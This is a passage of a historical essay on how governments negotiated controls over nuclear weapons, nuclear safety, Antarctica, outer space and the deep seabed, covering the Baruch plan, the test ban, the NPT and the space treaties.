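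The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs. Their army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and Bush argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States could be sure that the rest of the world could not arm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch's plan called for the United States to eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. But the Americans never specified what assurance would be enough. In July 1946, less than a month after the talks opened, they tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

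A third-party guarantor might have shortened the period of risk, but the only candidate was the United Nations, where the United States and its allies held most of the votes. A Soviet adviser predicted that any international authority would in practice be American.

### The vote and the Soviet test

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The next day the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

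The talks continued for almost three more years. In 1947 the Soviet delegates proposed letting the control body decide some matters by majority vote, an offer Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have explored. The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans argued that dismantling the mechanism mattered less than controlling the nuclear material inside it, and the Soviet side would not discuss control separately from destruction. The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the General Assembly suspended its work in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August, to the surprise of most American planners.

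### What was known in 1946

After Hiroshima, the general danger was clear to everyone. Many Americans expected any future major war to destroy cities and kill millions. The details were much less clear, even to the US government. In January 1946, American war planners assumed they could use 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. According to the historians Zaidi and Dafoe draw on, Stalin did not seem to fear either the bomb's effects or an arms race.

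Only the United States had the bomb, but nobody knew how long its monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, usually said twenty years. Other official estimates ranged from five to twenty-five. The monopoly lasted four years, close to what Bush and Conant had predicted. American officials doubted that the war-damaged Soviet economy could afford a bomb of its own, although its annual output was roughly fourteen times the cost of the American project.

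This mistake made a deal harder to reach. A government that expects its monopoly to last twenty years gives up far more by surrendering it than one that expects four. Wu argues that the faulty estimates encouraged American officials to think they could get international control on their own terms. The United States thought it had time to wait for a better offer. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he also had reason to let the talks drag on while his scientists worked.

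Both sides also had much to lose from restraint. The United States relied on the bomb to make up for its shrinking army. For the Soviet Union, inspection meant showing foreigners where its most important factories were. American planners were struggling to choose targets because they lacked this information, and several American generals favoured a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information to feel safe without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

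Side payments could in principle have helped. The main inducement offered was a share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, whose economic value was still unclear. Joseph Lieberman, later a United States senator, suggested in a book on the negotiations that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if the United States had recognized Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu considered this impossible to prove or disprove. Such a bargain would in any case have placed the burden on other countries.

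### Wide but shallow support

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the plans got as far as they did. A proposal for an international body to own every uranium mine would normally have sounded naive in 1945, yet within a year it was the basis of official American policy. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent war, new international institutions such as the United Nations, and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control.

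Many of the supporters had other motives or weak convictions. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned much of the public against cooperation, and Truman lost interest by the middle of the year, as relations with Moscow worsened. From then on both governments negotiated largely for propaganda. By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

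Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would probably not have prevented it. Better-informed officials or a more flexible negotiator would still have faced the problem of who should go first, Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, and the growing quarrel over Europe. Agreement would have required much larger changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance in both conventional and nuclear forces. The superpowers did agree on a test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, when both had nuclear arsenals.

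Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and one large shock could have changed its outcome, so the failure in 1946 does not show that states cannot control a weapon once they have seen it used. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest learning more from how people behaved during the episode, such as how they formed beliefs about their rivals, than from the result. The evidence about behavior is also uneven, because historians have written much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

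### Could an approach in 1944 have succeeded?

The strongest evidence that an agreement would have been easier to reach before the bomb existed is the date of Stalin's crash programme. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project in 1944, but Stalin made it an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, so he would have had less to give up a year earlier. The United States had no finished bombs to surrender in 1944, and the two countries were still allies. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons. If that was Stalin's reason, he might have responded differently to an American offer to forgo the bomb before it existed.

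There is also evidence that Stalin's refusal did not depend on Hiroshima. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and treated scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets. Bohr's plan required much more openness than the Soviet state allowed in any field. Stalin was also unlikely to value protection from the bomb, since it did not seem to frighten him even after he had seen what it could do.

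An agreement also needed the United States and Britain to be willing. Churchill expected the bomb to help the two countries dominate world affairs, and the September note committed them to developing it together after the war. Bohr could plausibly have persuaded them to tell Stalin about the project. This would have given away little that Soviet spies didn't already know, and it might have removed one cause of distrust. It is much harder to believe that they would have let an international body take over the project, or that Stalin would have opened his own country to inspection in return.

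By 1944, Washington and London already knew that they were ahead. A veil of uncertainty would have been more plausible around 1940 or 1941, when several countries were starting bomb projects and none could be sure of succeeding. But those countries included Germany and Japan, and the countries best placed to bargain over the bomb were soon at war with one another.

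## Nuclear agreements made after crises, 1963 to 1994

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements on nuclear weapons in 1963, when both had large arsenals and had recently come close to using them. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and its navy blockaded the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. President John F. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Within ten months the two governments set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned most kinds of nuclear test.

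### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Both governments had already proposed a faster link. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts that the United States included one in a draft treaty on general disarmament in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar item to its own draft in July. But the Soviet Union would not separate the link from the rest of its disarmament programme, which had no prospect of early agreement.

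In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States suggested that it and the Soviet Union adopt measures such as a direct communications link one at a time. On 20 June 1963 they signed a memorandum to set up the link. It was a telegraph cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither leader had to use it. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

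### Fallout in milk and teeth

The test ban had a longer history. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb of about 15 megatons at Bikini Atoll, almost double what its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. Talks on ending tests began the next year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health even though its own internal studies raised doubts.

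People outside the commission then began taking their own measurements, mainly of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that collects in bones and teeth because it chemically resembles calcium. *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, bought milk over the counter in 50 places in the United States and Canada. Its article *The milk all of us drink* (1959) reported that fresh milk now contained strontium-90 wherever readers bought it, and that milk supplied about 80 per cent of the strontium-90 Americans took in.

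In December 1958 a citizens' committee in St. Louis and scientists at Washington University began collecting children's baby teeth, and parents eventually donated 320,000. A baby tooth absorbs most of its strontium-90 shortly before and after birth, so the researchers could match the amount to a date. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the front teeth of bottle-fed children born in late 1954 contained more than three times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in late 1951. The physician Louise Reiss published these results in 1961, and Kennedy's science adviser discussed them with the president.

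The teeth gave a measure of exposure, but the resulting harm was much harder to estimate. Scientists disagreed about whether such small doses caused cancer. For genetic damage, *Consumer Reports* cited a United Nations estimate that a given dose to the whole population would eventually cause between 100 and 4,000 defective births per million people. Decades later, estimates still varied widely. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributed 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans to worldwide fallout, while the economist Keith Meyers attributed at least 395,000 American deaths to the Nevada tests alone.

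Governments agreed to ban atmospheric nuclear tests without knowing the danger from fallout even to within a factor of ten. They did know that everyone was exposed and which countries were responsible. They also knew that ending the tests would stop new fallout, whereas groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed when they did not know how much restraint would be enough.

Alvarez and Mangano credit the tooth survey with a key role in winning the Senate's approval of the treaty. Mangano is not a neutral judge, since he runs the organisation that now owns many of the teeth. Senators did hear about the results when Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a physician, testified in August 1963, but negotiators had already settled the text. American parents' fears cannot explain why Khrushchev had just accepted a limited ban after rejecting one for four years.

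### Why underground tests stayed legal

Negotiators originally aimed to ban all tests. Explosions in the air or under water leave traces that other countries can detect from outside, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a system of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests as small as five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The three nuclear powers then stopped testing while they negotiated.

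Bad data soon complicated the talks. American underground tests in late 1958 seemed to show that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes that resembled explosions than the Geneva experts had assumed, and that a ban would therefore need more inspections. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the new figures. The U.S. Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that the error took several years to become known.

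A crisis can also set an agreement back, as the U-2 affair and the Berlin crisis did with the test ban. In April 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests at first, and Khrushchev refused. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit disappeared. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

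After the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union were only a few inspections a year apart on underground tests. Khrushchev would accept two or three. The Americans had lowered their demand from 20 to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. If the number had been the only obstacle, they could probably have compromised.

But both sides had other reasons to avoid a complete ban. Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, argued in April 1963 that the United States needed vigorous testing in every environment to stay ahead. They also worried that the Soviet Union would cheat, but better verification would not have removed their main objection.

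On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished within ten days. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the treaty "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police". It needed no inspectors and no international body, and a country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

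Burr and Montford describe the Cuban crisis as one of several influences on Khrushchev's decision. The leaders had exchanged secret messages, and Kennedy had given a conciliatory speech in June that Khrushchev admired. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which was building its own bomb. W. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese.

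The US Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. They wanted the United States to run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its monitoring of other countries. Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

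### What the test ban changed

The ban reduced fallout. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that studies in six European countries found sharp falls in the strontium-90 in children's teeth. The ban did much less to slow the arms race. In 1963 nobody was sure how useful underground testing would be. By 1971 a Pentagon official was crediting it with making American missiles several times more effective than they would otherwise have been, so the superpowers had given up less than their generals feared.

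France and China still needed atmospheric tests to develop their weapons, and they refused to sign the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. France later held 50 such tests in the South Pacific, and China held 23, the last in 1980.

Limits on underground testing took much longer. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap these tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate did not approve the cap until 1990. Countries signed a ban on all tests in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the United States had already stopped testing. The Senate rejected the ban in 1999, and it is still not in force.

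### The Chernobyl conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Its members adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

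The convention on early notification requires a government to tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected as soon as an accident sends, or could send, radioactive material across a border. The government must say when and where the accident happened, and then supply details such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather. But the duty applies only if the release could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the government that has had the accident is the first to judge whether it must report it. Governments may choose to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but the convention does not require it.

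The convention on assistance lets a country ask for help directly or through the IAEA. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The country that asked normally directs the work on its own territory and may have to pay for it.

Neither convention regulates how countries design or run reactors. Rabitz argues that they mostly gave legal force to existing rules and practices. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Rabitz finds the same sequence in the protection of nuclear material, where a 1980 convention made the agency's recommendations from the 1970s binding.

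A treaty on preventing accidents took eight years. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires each country to have a regulator, license its power stations and submit regular reports for the other members to review. It has no inspectors. According to Rabitz, the convention turned the IAEA's technical recommendations into law without making them much stricter. Its article on unsafe reactors is especially weak. If a country cannot bring a reactor up to standard, the country should plan to shut it down "as soon as practically possible", and may consider its energy needs and the economic effects in choosing the date.

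Rabitz attributes this caution to lock-in, and his main evidence is that even an accident on the scale of Chernobyl did not lead to an overhaul of the rules. He also cites the legal scholar Menno Kamminga, who argues that the main rules followed the industry's preferences. Many of the gaps remained when Japan's Fukushima power station suffered meltdowns in 2011.

Reluctance to admit foreign inspectors would also have led to a similar treaty, and it existed before any country had a nuclear power station. Stalin objected to inspectors in 1946. Lock-in probably better explains why the details suited the operators, but Rabitz's evidence does not separate the two causes.

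Governments did accept strict measures when someone else helped pay for them. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed several Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the European Union, which contributed to the cost. The Convention on Nuclear Safety offered no comparable incentive.

### How fast and how costly

| Agreement | When governments settled it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
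| Hotline | 8 months after the Cuban crisis | Keeping a communications link working |
| Partial test ban | 9 months after the Cuban crisis | Moving tests underground |
| Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months after Chernobyl | Reporting serious accidents and answering requests for help |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years after Chernobyl | National regulation and reports to other members |
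| Comprehensive test ban | 41 years after talks on testing began; not in force | Ending all tests |

The agreements that came within a year of a crisis required little of their signatories and relied on existing ideas. Both superpowers had proposed a direct communications link before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans had offered a limited test ban in 1959, and the IAEA had its guidelines before Chernobyl. The crises made governments willing to settle for the part they could agree on, but not to accept inspection or give up weapons they wanted.

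Agreements seem to have been reached quickly only when they required little of states, but requiring little was not always enough. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, required little and still took eight years.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most of its members to renounce nuclear weapons. Ireland had raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the next year China tested its first bomb. One obstacle to the treaty was an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with European allies, which Soviet leaders feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. The United States had abandoned the plan by the time the superpowers agreed on a text.

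The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into two groups. Those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not pass them to anyone else. All other members promise never to acquire them, and accept IAEA inspections of their civil nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no date for it.

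The nuclear powers therefore gave up little. The many countries that had no weapons programme and no prospect of one also gave up little, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either. Countries that could have built one gave up the most, and several of them hesitated. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Some governments did not want to renounce the bomb permanently, so the treaty required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

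Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003. That is far fewer than the 25 Kennedy warned of, and Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite the violations. But Kennedy was describing a possibility, and many of the countries able to build a bomb might have decided against it even without the treaty. Some relied on American protection, and others found the project too expensive. The difference between 25 and nine therefore overstates the treaty's own effect.

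Verification also had limits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors later confirmed the violations.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the pattern in that it took ten years from the first proposal and no single crisis produced it. It departs from the pattern because many countries able to build a bomb made a real sacrifice by agreeing not to, and they kept to the agreement. Timing probably helped. By 1968 the danger was concrete because everyone knew what the weapon could do, but restraint was still fairly easy for most governments because they had not yet spent much on a weapon of their own. Restraint was already hard for the five nuclear powers, and the treaty let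 them keep their weapons.

Few countries have given up nuclear weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, as apartheid and its regional wars were ending. Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on its territory at independence, agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia. In return it received fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 by seizing Crimea, so any country offered similar terms has reason to ask for a stronger guarantee.

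## Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed

Governments wrote rules for Antarctica in 1959, outer space in 1967 and the deep seabed in 1982, before anyone could exploit what was there, whereas the nuclear agreements limited a weapon that several countries already had. The Antarctic and space treaties remain in force with their main terms unchanged. The leading industrial countries stayed out of the seabed mining rules, and most joined only after negotiators rewrote them in 1994. All three sets of rules came early, so something besides timing must explain the difference.

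### Antarctica: freezing the claims

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Five other countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made no claims and recognised none. All twelve took part in the International Geophysical Year of 1957-58, a worldwide research programme (Waller 1989, *Death of a Treaty*), and signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959.

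Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) leaves every government's legal position on territorial claims as it was. A country that joins neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing it does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Argentina builds a station on land that Britain also claims, the station does not improve Argentina's title to the land. The claimants therefore have much less reason to race one another.

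The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Each of the twelve may send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections, presumably because it had little to hide in Antarctica, while it was resisting even a few inspections a year on its own territory in the test-ban talks.

The treaty has no end date, but since 1991, thirty years after it entered into force, any government with a vote has been able to call a conference to review how it is working. The twelve original members have votes, as does any later member that does substantial research on the continent. A majority at the conference could approve a change, but it would take effect only if every voting government ratified it. If they had not all done so within two years, any member could leave by giving two years' notice. No government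 has ever called such a conference.

### From regulated mining to a ban

The treaty does not mention minerals, which became an issue in the 1970s. Waller reports an estimate that the continental shelf of West Antarctica might hold up to 45 billion barrels of oil and lists British Petroleum and Gulf among the interested companies. Other experts doubted that there were any deposits worth exploiting. A 1979 report to the U.S. Senate concluded that deep water, ice, storms and a short working season would make production prohibitively expensive.

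*The Antarctic Treaty System* (Rothwell, 1990) reports that fear of unregulated mining led the treaty's members to negotiate. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, they adopted a minerals convention that would have allowed mining under environmental controls. It needed ratification by 16 countries to take effect, including both superpowers and all seven countries with territorial claims, so any one claimant could block it.

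In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign the Antarctic minerals convention and would seek a complete ban on mining. France joined the campaign in August. Two accidents earlier that year had shown what oil does in cold water. An Argentine ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled far more in Alaska in March. Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

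Negotiators then needed just under a year to write its replacement, the Madrid Protocol of October 1991, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that the ban does not expire in 2048, contrary to common belief. Until 2048, every voting government must agree to lift it. After that, any of them may call a review conference, but a change would need ratification by all the countries that had a vote in 1991, and rules to control mining would have to be in force first. If a conference approves a change that does not take effect within three years, a member may withdraw from the Protocol.

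Knowledge of Antarctic geology hardly changed between 1988 and 1991, but alarm about the environment grew. A ban was easy to agree to because no company had a mine to close or a realistic plan to open one. Oil prices had also collapsed in 1986. The same governments might have found it much harder to switch to a ban if a drilling ship had struck oil in 1985.

### The path to the Outer Space Treaty

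In September 1960, President Eisenhower proposed applying the Antarctic principles to space. According to the U.S. Department of State, the Soviet Union would accept limits on military uses of space only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short-range and medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union dropped this condition after the partial test ban of 1963, and that October the General Assembly adopted a resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. The resolution had no provisions for verification, but the United States supported it because it judged its own tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit.

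Most of the remaining content came from other resolutions. One in 1961 declared that space was free for all to explore and that no state could claim sovereignty there. Another in December 1963 made states responsible for damage caused by their spacecraft.

*The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes lawyers' disagreement over how soon to write space law. One camp wanted to "make haste slowly". Chester Ward, the U.S. Navy's chief lawyer, compared early space law to a highway code written by legislators who had never seen how a modern car performs. Loftus Becker, the State Department's counsel, noted that no government had objected when Sputnik, the first satellite, flew over its territory in 1957, so a useful custom was already forming without a treaty. Their opponents pointed to the failure to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s and argued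 that law lagging behind a technology would lose control of it.

The Moon race strengthened the case for acting quickly. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, predicted that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Within weeks a Soviet probe made the first soft landing there. In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty and urged governments not to lose time (Johnson 1966, *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration*).

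### Why both superpowers wanted it before a landing

American officials feared that whoever landed first might claim territory. A State Department paper that Buono quotes warned that such claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth". They would also limit everyone else's freedom to explore.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of winning the race to the Moon. The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* argues that Johnson wanted to spend less on space because of the Vietnam War, and so needed insurance against losing. Its main evidence is a 1966 State Department paper that recommended "de-fusing the space race" and described the proposed treaty as a step towards this. American officials believed the Soviet lunar programme was on track, but it was in serious trouble, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had died that January. The essay infers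 that Soviet leaders were also worried about losing.

The essay is partisan, since it blames the treaty for halting the development of space and argues for ending the ban on owning land there. Its account of Soviet motives is weak, because it attributes the worry to Khrushchev, who had lost power in 1964. But its account of American motives rests on a document and fits what both governments did. If each thought the other might reach the Moon first, a rule that nobody could own it was safer than a race to claim it. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the veil of uncertainty. After American astronauts landed in July 1969, the rule would have restrained the only country able to send people to the Moon.

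Johnson had political reasons too. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick treaty to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. He also hoped that moving quickly would keep communications satellites, a complicated and potentially profitable subject, out of the text.

The drafts that the two governments submitted in June 1966 agreed on about 80 per cent of the content, by Goldberg's recollection. The talks then stalled on two points. The Soviet Union wanted the right to use satellite-tracking stations in any country that hosted American ones. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had agreements with the United States on such stations, objected. The United States wanted free access to any installation on the Moon, while the Soviet Union insisted on visits "on a basis of reciprocity" and with notice. The two governments settled both points in private talks by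 December, when the Soviet side gave way on the tracking stations and got its wording on lunar visits. The Americans gave up little on the Moon because nobody had built a base there, whereas the tracking stations already existed and their hosts would not open them to everyone.

### What Articles II and IV forbid

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating outer space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. The United States therefore acquired no territory by landing on the Moon. Article VI partly closes the loophole for companies by making governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requiring them to authorise and supervise it. But the treaty does not specify whether a company that digs up lunar ice or metal owns it.

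Article IV bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, installing them on the Moon or planets, or stationing them elsewhere in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, an omission India called "disastrous" during the talks, and it allows military satellites. Nuclear missiles may also fly through space on their way to a target, because this does not count as stationing them in space.

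That last distinction mattered at once. Two days before the signing ceremony in January 1967, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to enter a partial orbit and attack the United States from the south, a direction American early-warning radars did not cover. Some officials at the State Department and NASA thought the weapon clearly broke the treaty. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that it did not, because the missile never completed an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union stopped testing it in 1971 because, according to a 1991 Russian military report, the United States had no effective missile defenses to evade.

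The historian Walter McDougall dismissed the Outer Space Treaty's protection of space as "all show and no substance". American defense officials were calm about the treaty. Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that American military work in space would probably double. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defense secretary, conceded that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a few nuclear weapons but thought they would pose no significant threat. Missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate than orbital weapons. Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, though they think it too simple to say that no useful weapon can be banned.

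Buono thinks the critics go too far. Air Force officers had spent a decade promoting weapons in space, so the ban did rule out something influential people wanted. Even Wheeler expected world opinion to restrain a government considering breaking the treaty. No state has broken the ban on stationing nuclear weapons in space. In 2024, though, the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

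### The common heritage of mankind

Developing countries cared more about who would profit. The promise that space activities would benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, was in the preamble until Brazil had it moved into Article I during the 1966 talks. This made it a duty, but nobody defined the benefit. J. W. Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought that some countries expected free use of American communications satellites. President William Tubman of Liberia had unsuccessfully asked for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration itself.

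In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed a stronger principle for the ocean floor. He wanted the seabed beyond national waters to become the common heritage of mankind, so that poor countries would share the proceeds of mining it. Parts of the seabed are covered with potato-sized lumps of rock called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970 with no votes against, and negotiations on a full law of the sea began in 1973.

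The drafting of a treaty on the Moon overlapped with these talks. Dula, a Houston lawyer who opposed the treaty, dates the first draft to a Soviet proposal in 1971 and the compromise text to July 1979. The Moon Agreement calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Once mining was about to become feasible, the agreement's members were to set up an international regime to manage the resources and share the benefits equitably, with special regard for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration.

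American opponents of the Moon treaty objected that they could not tell what they would be agreeing to. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* quotes Dula's warning that companies could not invest while a "nebulous future international regime" might take their investments. United Technologies and the Aerospace Industries Association opposed parts of the treaty, as did the L-5 Society, which promoted space settlement. According to the National Space Society, the L-5 Society's successor, Leigh Ratiner testified at a Senate hearing that the United States should refuse to sign until negotiators had defined "common heritage" in a separate protocol. When a senator asked whether the State Department could get a good definition, Ratiner said no.

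Neither superpower joined the Moon Agreement, nor did China, and fewer than twenty countries ever have. It was in effect a framework convention that left the difficult terms for a later protocol, and the countries with the most to lose refused to join before those terms were settled.

### The seabed rules of 1982 and 1994

The seabed negotiators did write detailed mining terms into their treaty. Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, adopted in 1982, created an International Seabed Authority to license all mining beyond national waters. A company applying for a site had to find two of similar value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners could be required to sell their technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms. The rules limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Members would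 help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Fifteen years after commercial production began, a conference would review the system, and three quarters of the members could eventually impose changes on the rest.

Industrial countries expected their own companies to do the mining. Several groups of firms, mostly American, European and Japanese, had tested equipment in the Pacific in the 1970s, and in 1980 Congress had passed a law that let the United States license its companies without an international treaty. In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan announced that he would not sign the convention. He objected to the technology transfers, the production limits and the prospect of amendments binding the United States without its consent. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. Other industrial countries signed but delayed ratifying, and most ratifications over the next decade came from developing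 countries.

Seabed mining then began to look less profitable. Metal prices fell during the 1980s, mines on land proved sufficient, and the consortia wound down their work. The United Nations began informal talks on Part XI in 1990, and governments adopted a revised version in July 1994. It dropped the compulsory technology transfers and the production limits, and freed members from financing the Enterprise. It also gave industrial countries enough votes to block decisions in the Authority's Council, and reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy if it joined. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within three years. President Bill Clinton signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

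### Who owns what a company digs up

The question Article II left open had little practical importance until companies began to promise space mining. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens ownership of any resources they extract in space, but declared that it claimed no sovereignty over the places where they extract them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws by 2021.

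Supporters of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics answer that Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use", and that mining uses up the ground, whereas fishing does not use up the sea. O'Brien goes further in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, arguing that any exclusion breaches Article II, including a "safety zone" around a country's equipment.

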